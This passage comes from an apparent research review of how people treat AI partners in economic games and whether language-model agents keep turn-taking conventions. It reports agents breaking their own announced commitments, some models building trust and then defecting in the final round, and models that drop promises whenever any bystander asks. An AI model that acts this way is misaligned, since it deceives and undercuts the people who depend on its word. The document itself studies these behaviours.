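The penalty against AI agents also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. In one-round trust games and Prisoner's Dilemmas, the Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, but the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

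### Selfish, cooperative and fair partners

Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI's behavior can remove the penalty. They recruited 1,152 students in China and assigned 144 to each of eight versions of an experiment. Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner every round. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Before choosing, both players sent two short, non-binding messages.

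The partners were either other students or agents built on GPT-4. The agents had the same instructions apart from a short description of their character.

- The cooperative agent was to maximise both players' payoffs, care about its partner's feelings and help without competing.
- The selfish agent was to maximise its own payoff and ignore its partner's.
- The fair agent was to maximise its own payoff while also caring about fairness and its partner's payoff, though it gave its own interests somewhat more weight.

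In half the versions, the researchers told students whether their partners were people or machines, and in the other half said only that partners could be either. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much less students cooperated with each agent than with other students.

| Agent | Students knew it was a machine | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.11 (could be chance) | 0.07 (could be chance) |
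| Cooperative | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Selfish | 0.97 | 0.46 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the fair agent overcame the machine penalty. However, with 144 students on each side, the data are also compatible with a modest penalty of about a third of a standard deviation.

Some of the penalty also remained in how often students broke their promises. In 87.5 percent of rounds, they and the fair agent agreed to cooperate, a higher rate than between students. But students broke these agreements more often than they broke agreements with people. The extra agreements seem to have made up for the extra broken promises.

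### Why constant helpfulness did worse

The cooperative agent almost always cooperated and kept its promises. Students rated it more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, but cooperated with it less. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), the students also considered it less intelligent than a person and often exploited it.

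The payoffs alone do not explain this. Defecting raises a player's payoff from 70 to 80 against a partner who is sure to cooperate, and from 10 to 40 against one who defects, so students gained least by defecting against the agent that always cooperated. Students who cared only about money would have defected against every kind of partner, since they never met the same one twice.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to strong reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate even without a selfish reason and to stop when the other side doesn't cooperate. People tend to behave this way and may respond best to partners who do too. The fair agent came closest to this behavior. It usually cooperated but sometimes broke an agreement, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result, according to human judges who read its reasoning. On this account, students treated the fair agent as somebody to reciprocate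 with, whereas the cooperative agent helped them regardless of what they did.

Students' guesses about each other fit this account. The researchers paid students a bonus for correctly estimating how often other participants cooperated. Students who played with the fair agent gave the highest estimates, while those who played with the cooperative agent were divided between expecting others to repay its help and expecting them to exploit it. These estimates were the best predictor of whether a student cooperated. But people often assume others act as they do, so students' own choices could have shaped their estimates rather than the other way round.

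Across the three agents in the experiment, students cooperated most with those that broke a few promises, but this does not show that breaking promises makes people more cooperative. Those were mostly fair agents, which also differed from the others in what they wrote and how they reasoned. An agent may also have broken its promise because a student's messages seemed evasive. To isolate the effect of broken promises, researchers would have to vary only how often an otherwise identical agent withdraws cooperation.

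### What the label alone costs

People might treat an AI worse because it behaves differently or because they know it is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) separated these possibilities. Its 2,234 American participants bargained in groups of three, and each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person and nobody knew their own label.

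Each group kept the same members and labels for ten rounds and divided 12 points in each round. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds, even if this left the third with nothing. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and fell steadily to zero over two minutes, so everyone had a reason to agree quickly. One randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

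The table shows the results for groups that contained both labels.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less. Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but about 71 percent of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. The gap appeared even when all three players agreed to the division, so a group can include an AI in every agreement and still give it less.

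The difference began with the opening proposals. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered an average of 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI. They may have expected an AI to accept less or thought that it deserved less, and the experiment does not distinguish between these reasons.

Godazgar and colleagues also varied what the AI label meant. Some participants read that AI players acted independently, and others read that AI players might be deciding for people who had delegated their choices. The gap was £0.160 a round in the first case and £0.148 in the second. These figures are too close to show a real difference, although a small one is possible. The gap also didn't clearly change over the ten rounds.

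The design isolates the effect of the label well, but people who meet a real AI also learn from how it plays. In this study, the opponents labeled as AI were people and played like people, though only 9 percent of participants later reported having doubted that the AI players were real.

### Bargaining for somebody else

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested more directly whether it matters who receives an AI's earnings. At the University of Osaka, 78 people played ten rounds of a game about dividing 100 points, with a different pairing each round. The first player proposed a division. If the second player rejected it, they made a counteroffer, and if that was rejected too, the first player made a final offer. Each further stage reduced the value of the first player's points by 40 percent and the second player's by 60 percent.

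The researchers assigned 26 people to each of three versions. One group bargained with other participants. Another bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's payment. The third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but each participant had a 50 percent chance of being paid what an AI had earned from somebody else, instead of their own earnings. Points conceded to the AI could therefore become another person's money.

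| Partner | Average opening offer from a person | Unequal opening offers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI whose points benefited nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI whose points might go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

"Unequal" here means an offer of less than 50 points. People offered the AI about three points less than they offered each other. When the AI might have a human beneficiary, people were much more willing to accept its proposals, but their own offers were not clearly more generous.

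GPT-5.4 nearly always opened by offering 40 points and keeping 60. A person could not gain by rejecting this offer, because even all 100 points at the next stage would be worth only 40 to them. Rejecting it was therefore a way to punish the AI, or to refuse an unfair deal on principle, at one's own expense. People rejected about one in seven unequal offers when the AI's points went to nobody, compared with one in forty when a person might have lost money.

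Self-interest does not easily explain this change. Participants in the third version had only a 50 percent chance of being paid their own earnings, so rejecting an offer cost them half as much on average, yet they rejected fewer offers.

Another possible explanation is that some participants thought their payment might depend on the earnings of the AI they were playing with, which would have given them little reason to care who got the larger share. To avoid hinting at the behaviour they expected, Fu and colleagues had told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings. A survey afterwards found that most participants understood the rule, but many also said it had not strongly affected their decisions. With only 26 people in each version, the result needs to be replicated.

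### From dividing money to taking turns

None of these experiments tested turn-taking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma, each side is tempted to take advantage of the other in every round. The bargaining games let players divide the points equally in a single round. In the Battle of the Sexes, a person who fails to coordinate with the AI earns nothing.

The machine penalty should therefore matter more for starting to take turns than for continuing. Once a pair is alternating, a person who ignores the AI's turn loses 7 points unless the AI yields. At the start, the person has to guess what the AI will do. With payoffs of 10 and 7, a person who expects the AI to yield more than 41 percent of the time does better in a single round by insisting. Someone who believes that machines are built to be accommodating may easily expect that. They could then establish a dominance convention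 without disliking machines or thinking about fairness.

The lower opening offers in both bargaining studies support the idea that people would ask more of an AI at the start. The group bargaining study also suggests that this disadvantage can last through repeated play with the same partners. But players in that study could replace one partner with another, so an AI had much less leverage than it would in a pair that has to coordinate.

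The Osaka result on accepting offers may also apply to coordination games, though this is more speculative. Rejecting an offer is like forcing a collision in that both sides lose. If people are reluctant to force a collision when another person may lose out, an assistant acting for somebody might do better by claiming its turn than by waiting for its partner to offer it.

### Should an AI always yield?

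People may be right to give an AI fewer turns. Suppose a person plays ten rounds with an AI whose points are worth nothing to anybody. Taking turns would earn the person 85 points, compared with 100 if the AI always gave way, and would make no one better off. A rule that the person always goes first would also avoid the collisions that usually happen before players settle on a convention.

This argument is a reason to doubt that overcoming the machine penalty is always good. Wang and colleagues do not mention anyone who received the points their agents earned. If nobody did, then the students who cooperated with the fair agent gave up money without benefiting anyone, and those who exploited the cooperative agent harmed nobody.

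The argument assumes that the AI has no welfare of its own. The students apparently tended to agree, since they rated all three agents as less able to feel than people. If an AI could be better or worse off, its turns would matter for its own sake, and having it always yield would need a different defence.

Even without that possibility, the argument fails when an AI acts for another person. If your assistant always yields when it arranges meetings with me, I earn 100 points and you earn 70, so the loss falls on you rather than the AI. The rule also fails if we both send such assistants, because each would go to the place the other side prefers. We would never meet, and both of us would earn nothing.

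People don't reliably treat an AI better when it represents a person. Godazgar and colleagues found no clear improvement in treatment when participants thought an AI might represent somebody. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants treated an AI worse than a person, even though a real person always received the AI's payoff. Someone who delegates to an AI may therefore get worse terms than they would in person, and an assistant that yields as a rule would add to that loss.

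Another objection is that yielding teaches people to take more. The students' exploitation of the cooperative agent gives this some support, but in that game exploiting a cooperator cut the pair's total from 140 points to 90. In the Battle of the Sexes, the total is 17 whoever gives way, so a person who gets their way every round does no harm if the AI's points benefit nobody.

The habit becomes a problem when the AI later needs a turn. An office assistant might give up a meeting room every week for months because nobody it serves needs it, then need it for a colleague's job interview. By then the other side may regard the room as theirs, and the assistant would have to start a dispute to get it. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Wang and colleagues changed partners every round, so an agent's generosity could not affect how the same person treated it later.

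An AI may also need its turns to do work that its partner depends on. Suppose a scientist and an AI agent share a laboratory instrument. The scientist uses it for experiments, and the agent uses it to run the calibrations that keep those experiments accurate. If the agent gave up every slot, the scientist would get more time on the instrument but eventually couldn't trust the results. For the scientist's sake, then, the agent should sometimes refuse to give up its slot.

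That doesn't entitle the agent to half the slots. If calibration takes one slot in ten, the agent should have one in ten, and strict alternation would give it five and waste four. An assistant acting for a colleague with an equal claim to the instrument would have a much better case for alternating. Always yielding is a sensible default only when nobody would lose by it, and an agent often can't tell from the game's payoffs alone whether anyone would.

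## Whether AI agents keep to a convention

An agent that takes turns in ordinary rounds may stop doing so when something changes. Its partner may make a mistake, or the game may reach its last round, after which the partner can no longer respond. The agent may see a chance to push for a better deal. It may also lose its memory of earlier rounds, or its developer may replace it with a new version. Each of these is a separate test, because an agent that forgives every mistake could still start insisting on its own favourite outcome when it meets a partner who gives in easily.

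Researchers have mostly studied these situations in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, where keeping to a pattern means continuing to cooperate. Some of their results apply to turn-taking much better than others.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

The broadest evidence comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. There were 51,906 trials, each a complete game, usually of ten rounds. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted partners. The other nine, which were more powerful, played only scripted partners, with one trial for each combination of game and script.

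The models coordinated at similar rates, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their rates of cooperation in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did.

The coordination rates pool results from six games, which makes them less reassuring than they may sound. One game is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so the players have no shared interest in coordinating. Two are versions of the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. The models played these against three scripts, one that always chose the first option, one that always chose the second and one that alternated. This is close to the test that Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4, but with many newer models. In that earlier test, GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred.

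Affonso reports no separate results for the Battle of the Sexes, though anyone could calculate them from the public data. The pooled rates are no substitute. The table shows why with two imaginary models, giving the number of rounds, out of ten, in which each would match each script.

| | Script always picks the model's favourite | Script always picks the other option | Script alternates | Overall rate |
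|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a stubborn partner after one round, but never takes turns | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Takes turns, but never gives in to a stubborn partner | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

Both rates fall within the range Affonso found, and the model that refuses to take turns has the higher one.

### When the partner makes a mistake

Suppose A and B have been alternating, and B mistakenly goes to the ballet on A's turn. They end up at different events and earn nothing. Their next choices depend on the rule each has been following.

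| How both players respond | Each player's points over the next ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Return to the schedule | 85 |
| Play the mixed equilibrium from then on | 41 on average |
| Copy what the other did in the previous round | 0 |

Copying works only while one player insists and the other gives way. After the mistake, both have just insisted, so both insist again, and they keep colliding until one of them makes another mistake. Lau and Mui's strategy avoids this only by having the players switch to the mixed equilibrium after any breach. A pair can therefore take turns flawlessly for months under a rule that a single mistake would break.

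The evidence on how models respond to a breach comes from social dilemmas. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes GPT-4 as unforgiving in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even if the other player cooperated again. Affonso measured how often newer models cooperated in the round after their partner cooperated or defected.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
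|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A low score in the last column does not show that a model would keep defecting after one mistake by an otherwise reliable partner. Affonso treats the column as a measure of forgiveness and calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, which seems too strong. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move, would score zero in that column, yet it returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does. The figures also include partners scripted to defect every time, and cooperating again with one of those would just lose points.

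Yao and colleagues tested a single breach more directly in their production game, in which cooperating means producing less. In round 6, they made an agent's partner raise its production to 5.625 units, above the usual 3.75, and the agent raised its own to 5. When the partner then cut its production to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. But the partner had in effect apologized by giving up part of its normal share. A partner that had raised production by mistake might just return to its usual level, and the experiment does not show how the agent would have responded to that.

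Being able to explain a mistake also helps agents return to cooperation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), language models played a game in which random errors sometimes changed their moves. After mutual defection, one type of agent returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. When a player has honestly announced its next move, its partner has a reason to attribute an unexpected defection to chance. Even with messages, the agents did not recover immediately from most of these breakdowns.

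### When the last round arrives

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, so they knew which round was last. The table shows how often each of four models cooperated, averaged over all ten-round social dilemmas and all partners.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
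| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |

For comparison, Affonso cites last-round cooperation of 10 to 20 percent among people. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before. Its rate was only 57 percent, at least partly because some of its partners had defected throughout. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round 9 but in none in round 10.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models build trust and then exploit it. But Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

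Neither result transfers directly to turn-taking, because defecting has a different payoff there. In Affonso's standard Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and a lone defector earns 5, so defecting on a cooperator in the last round gains 2 points. In the last round of the Battle of the Sexes, an agent earns 7 points if it yields on its partner's turn and nothing if it insists. The selfish reasoning that would lead Gemini 3 Pro to defect in the first game should lead it to yield in the second, so it could score zero on Affonso's test and still alternate perfectly to the end.

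The same difference appeared among people. In Sibly and colleagues' study, people who took turns without communicating stopped doing so near the end far more often when they could gain by insisting. There is very little direct evidence on language models. In Akata and colleagues' study, a script that alternated between the options chose its own favourite in round 10, and GPT-4 yielded in that round when it played first and had to predict the script's move before choosing.

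Affonso's results matter more for arrangements in which an agent gains immediately by insisting. Two assistants might trade favours, with one giving up a meeting room this week and the other returning the favour next week. Whichever assistant owes the last favour can gain by not returning it. An agent that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro would then be a poor partner near the end of a project, even if it had been reliable until then.

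### When pushing might pay

Partway through a coordination game, an agent can gain by refusing to take turns if its partner gives in soon enough. A selfish agent might therefore keep taking turns with a firm partner but stop with one that gives in easily.

Researchers could detect this with a script that alternates until the agent refuses a turn, then yields in every later round. Affonso's three scripts for the Battle of the Sexes do not respond to the model's moves, so refusing a turn cannot make them yield.

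Experiments on broken promises offer some indirect evidence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave each of nine models a promise it had supposedly made in public, showed it the other players' promises and then had it choose an action privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In games with two options, they took more than 70 percent of the opportunities to gain by breaking them. However, the experimenters wrote the promises, and a model may be less likely to keep a promise it did not choose.

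Shi and colleagues define the gain from breaking a promise as the best payoff a player could get if everyone else kept their word, minus its payoff from keeping its own. If both players in the Battle of the Sexes have promised to go to the football, neither can gain by breaking the promise, because going to the ballet alone earns nothing. The high rates therefore come from situations that a pair with an agreed schedule does not face in any single round.

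In a second experiment, the same team let models write their own announcements (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Lie*). Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced a move and then acted. The share of announcements that agents broke ranged from 0 to 98.6 percent and depended as much on the game as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 61.9 percent of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, but none in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so that slacking can hurt the slacker too.

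The volunteer's dilemma is the most like a dispute over turns of the six games, because somebody has to accept the worse outcome. In it, GPT-5.2 broke 10 percent of its announcements in the first round and between 33 and 38 percent by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to leave the job to agents who were willing to do it. If so, it treated accommodating partners much as a stubborn player would.

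Agents sometimes break their announcements in ways that benefit the whole group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama 4 Maverick agents kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. In groups that mixed different models, only some models treated announcements as commitments, and the resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. An assistant that relies on being told "you can have it next week" could therefore lose out for a long time to one that doesn't treat those words as a commitment.

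### What people and GPT-5.2 promised each other

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied promises between people and an AI. In British university laboratories, 234 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. After every round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing, so nobody knew which round would be the last. If both players cooperated, they earned 30 points each, and if both defected, they earned 17 each. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Most participants played with GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI, while 54 played with each other.

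| Partner | When they could chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

One conversation at the start worked almost as well as talking throughout. In an earlier experiment between people, with the same payoffs, talking before every round raised cooperation from 79 to 90 percent. Anwar and Georgalos think the results differ because GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little to repair in later conversations. But in the earlier experiment, one move in ten was also misreported at random, which would create more misunderstandings to clear up whether the partner was a person or an AI.

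When they could talk, people cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with each other, although the gap in the AI's favour shrank to three points in the last three games. The experiment did not include pairs of people who could not talk, so it cannot show whether talking removed a tendency to cooperate less with machines or whether people had no such tendency.

In conversations before the first round, 97.5 percent of GPT-5.2's contributions included a commitment, compared with 39 percent of people's, and 95.5 percent included a threat to punish defection, compared with 11 percent of people's. GPT-5.2 often said that it would cooperate and would respond to a defection by defecting in the next round.

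Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept 94 to 98 percent of their promises to cooperate if the partner did, but carried out only 50 percent of their threats. These figures combine people and the AI, and when the two sides could talk before every round, GPT-5.2 made about 510 of the 520 promises of this kind and about 544 of the 558 threats. The figures must therefore mostly describe the AI, although Anwar and Georgalos present them as a fact about the participants.

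Read that way, they are good evidence that GPT-5.2 follows a cooperative rule it has announced, provided its partner does too. The threats are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 may have been bluffing, or it may have relented because the person apologised in the chat. Ignoring some defections is useful when they are mistakes, but a person who notices that GPT-5.2 doesn't carry out half its threats also has a reason to defect more.

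The evidence on people's own promises is weaker. When two people played together, cooperation followed 85 percent of messages that included a commitment and 78 percent of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. When people played with GPT-5.2 without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 percent of games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those games. GPT-5.2 then punished the person for an average of 2.4 rounds, in games that lasted about five.

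A single conversation might be enough for turn-taking too, if the two sides settle who goes first. Agreeing only to "both cooperate" does not settle that. Later conversations would mainly help after a mistake, when the two sides have to agree whose turn is next.

### After a reset or an upgrade

The experimenters reset GPT-5.2 before each of the seven games, so it had no record of the earlier ones. It still opened with cooperation at least 89 percent of the time. An agent can restart a cooperative pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma without any memory, because the pattern always opens with cooperation. When agents take turns, the right move depends on who went last. An assistant that stores the rule "we alternate" but not who had the room last week has an even chance of claiming it out of turn.

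The two sides can reduce this risk by tying turns to something they can both look up. If one party has the room in odd weeks and the other in even weeks, the assistant only needs the rule and a calendar. The assistant also recovers from mistakes more easily, since a collision one week does not change whose turn it is the next.

An agent may not know what it will be able to remember. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent cannot keep because of its set-up. For example, an assistant without memory between sessions might say "I'll let you have it next time", and the other person would have no way of telling that it had stored nothing.

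*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that expanding what language models could recall weakened their intention to cooperate in repeated social dilemmas. This doesn't establish that a longer record would disrupt turn-taking, but an agent that can look up every past collision has more grounds for grievance than one that knows only the schedule.

Replacing the model can change behaviour even if the record survives. The table shows how often successive versions cooperated in Affonso's social dilemmas.

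| Older version | Newer version | Cooperation, older | Cooperation, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | 50.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 71.5% |

Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By these figures, defection rose from about 50 to 94 percent, which is less than double but still a drastic change for anyone who relied on the older model. Because the changes go in both directions, a buyer could not have guessed them from the version number.

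OpenAI's models had very similar coordination rates despite these swings in cooperation. Still, a person whose assistant is upgraded might find that the new version coordinates with them just as often but no longer takes turns. Affonso started every trial with an empty history, and so did not test whether a new version would continue its predecessor's pattern. Researchers could test this by letting one version establish alternation with a partner and then giving the record of play to the next version.

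A written record also raises the question of who may change it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), agents in a simulated workplace chat had made promises to particular people. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even if they had made it to someone else. Nearly all the models also obeyed a bystander who told them to reinstate a released promise. A colleague outside the arrangement could therefore end an assistant's turn-taking with a single message. Telling the models who was entitled to release a promise corrected their habit of deferring to anyone. An agent could also keep its own ledger of which promises still stood.

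## Training agents to fit their partners' conventions

An agent can follow its own convention consistently and still fail with a partner who learned a different one. Developers often train agents by self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself. The copies adapt to each other, so any signal they settle on works between them. A program that starts from different random settings may settle on another signal.

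*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tested how well agents trained by self-play coordinate with each other in Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and they share one score of up to 25. The 12 agents, trained with a leading self-play method, averaged 24 points with copies of themselves and 2.5 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

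### Removing arbitrary labels

Other-play, the remedy Hu and colleagues proposed, is no longer current, but later work still builds on it. They explained it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Under self-play, one pair of copies might settle on lever 4 and another on lever 7, so an agent from the first pair would score nothing when matched with an agent from the second.

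Other-play changes the training in three steps.

1. The designers list the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave the payoffs unchanged. Here, they can shuffle the nine 1-point levers in any order.
2. In every training game, each copy sees its own random relabelling, so one copy's lever 4 may be the other's lever 7.
3. The agent learns whichever choice earns the most on average across these relabellings.

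An agent that chooses a 1-point lever now matches its partner one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If it chooses the odd lever, it always matches and earns 0.9. Every agent trained this way learns to choose the odd lever, so agents that have not trained together can coordinate.

In Hanabi, shuffling the colours raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.5 to 15.3. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

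Other-play does not solve the problem Goyal and Janssen raised of how to interpret a precedent. If two agents match by chance on one of two equally good levers, the rules "choose the same lever again" and "both switch" work however the levers are labelled, so agents trained separately could learn different rules. Hu and colleagues argued that no learning rule does better than other-play when both sides use the same rule, though a follow-up, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), describes their proof as informal.

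People also have their own conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that methods like other-play avoid specialised conventions by design, and so fail with partners who use them.

### Watching the group first

An older method starts from the group's existing convention. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) gave an agent a few observations of the group it would join.

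Suppose an AI driver will work in a town where everyone keeps left, and it trains in simulation with a copy of itself. The two drivers score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. If the agent keeps left with probability p, so does its copy. Keeping left then earns an average of p and keeping right earns 1 − p, so training pushes p up if it starts above 0.5 and down if it starts below. With random starting points, about half the agents learn to keep right, which is the wrong side for the town.

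Observationally augmented self-play works as follows.

1. The designers record a few of the group's actions, along with the situation in which each occurred.
2. The agent trains by self-play as before, but it also earns credit for giving the recorded actions a high probability. With one record of a driver keeping left, it maximises

average payoff + λ × log(p),

where λ sets the weight of the record.

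3. The designers can reduce λ as training goes on, so that the record steers the agent early without distorting what it finally learns.

For a simple learner that adjusts the log-odds of keeping left, a λ of 0.1 moves the tipping point from 0.5 to about 0.36. If λ is above 0.125, the learner ends up keeping left from every starting point. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes this as enlarging the "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the group's convention.

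Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method with ten simulated cars on a grid, where self-play had produced two incompatible conventions about which side to use. Using self-play, the agent needed only a few observations of each car to learn the right convention, but imitating the same observations without self-play was not enough. The partners in these tests were all programs.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents chose actions from their current observations, without remembering earlier rounds. To learn turn-taking, such agents would need records in which each observation included who had the last turn. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish perfect alternation from a series of coin tosses.

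### Language models that meet as strangers

Language models can read a game's rules without training on it, but they also make up private conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a lamp on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall that hides the animal from Bob. They have never agreed on what the lamp means, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall for a sure total of 5.

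Many models used the lamp anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" meant cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it meant dog. Some agents relied on alphabetical order, which would be reversed for a partner reading the rules in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a shared written principle to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary signal or on a role assignment that could be flipped. The table shows average scores when five models each wrote a program to play both roles.

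| | Both roles from the same program | Roles from different models' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the principle | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| With the principle | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In a separate test, four models chose their moves directly. With the principle, every pairing scored exactly 5 in every game, though each pairing played only five games. Giving the models examples of good coordination in other games worked less reliably.

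Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall at most 11 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at its lowest reasoning setting but removed it 74 percent of the time at its highest.

The principle had a serious drawback in repeated play. In a ten-round version of the game, where a pair could work out the meaning of a signal over the rounds, copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points without the principle. With it, they averaged 50, because they took the safe option every time and never built a convention. In another game, two players had to cross a fragile bridge one after the other. With the principle, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast stopped breaking the bridge, but they failed more often overall because each waited for the other to go first.

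Turn-taking depends on the kind of role assignment that the principle discourages. Either party could take the first good turn, so an agent that followed the principle literally might never start taking turns.

### Measuring how much a pair relies on convention

A low score with a new partner suggests that an agent relied on a private convention, but it doesn't identify the convention. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured conventions in Hanabi more directly. They calculated how often a player's cards would be expected to fail if the hints had only their literal meaning, then subtracted how often the cards actually failed. They call the difference the convention gap.

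For example, a colour hint doesn't reveal a card's number, so playing the card immediately is risky. Based on the hint's literal meaning alone, the most convention-reliant agents should have failed 41.1 percent of the time when they did this. They failed only 0.8 percent of the time, because they had learned that a colour hint also means "play this card".

| Players | Overall convention gap, in percentage points |
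|---|---|
| Level 1 agent, trained to read hints literally | 1.6 |
| Level 5 agent, trained to interpret hints through four earlier levels | 21.7 |
| People | 26.2 |

The level 5 agent averaged 24.2 points a game, while the people averaged 18.5. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent shares human conventions.

The largest difference was in hints that pointed to a different card from the one they described. When people responded to a colour hint by immediately playing a card that no hint had touched, the literal risk of failure was 69.6 percent, but they failed only 5.7 percent of the time. The agents rarely made this kind of play. The human games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may not make such plays either.

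Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the level 5 agents from using their conventions. Blocking eight of the most important ones one at a time lowered the score by amounts that added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84. When only one was blocked, the agents could partly convey the same meaning in another way. Similarly, if a designer forbids a single unfair habit, the advantage might return in another form, though neither player in Hanabi has an advantage to protect because both get the same score.

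### Vehicles and pedestrians

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which the players' interests conflict. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle as they approach the same crossing. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains another 50. A collision leaves the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

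Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 crossings by 96 people and sorted them by the two players' combined score. In the highest-scoring crossings, the outcome became clear early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position or speed tended to go first. The researchers put these three patterns in a prompt for language models. The models responded too slowly for live play, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate the models' decisions and had 24 new people play with those networks.

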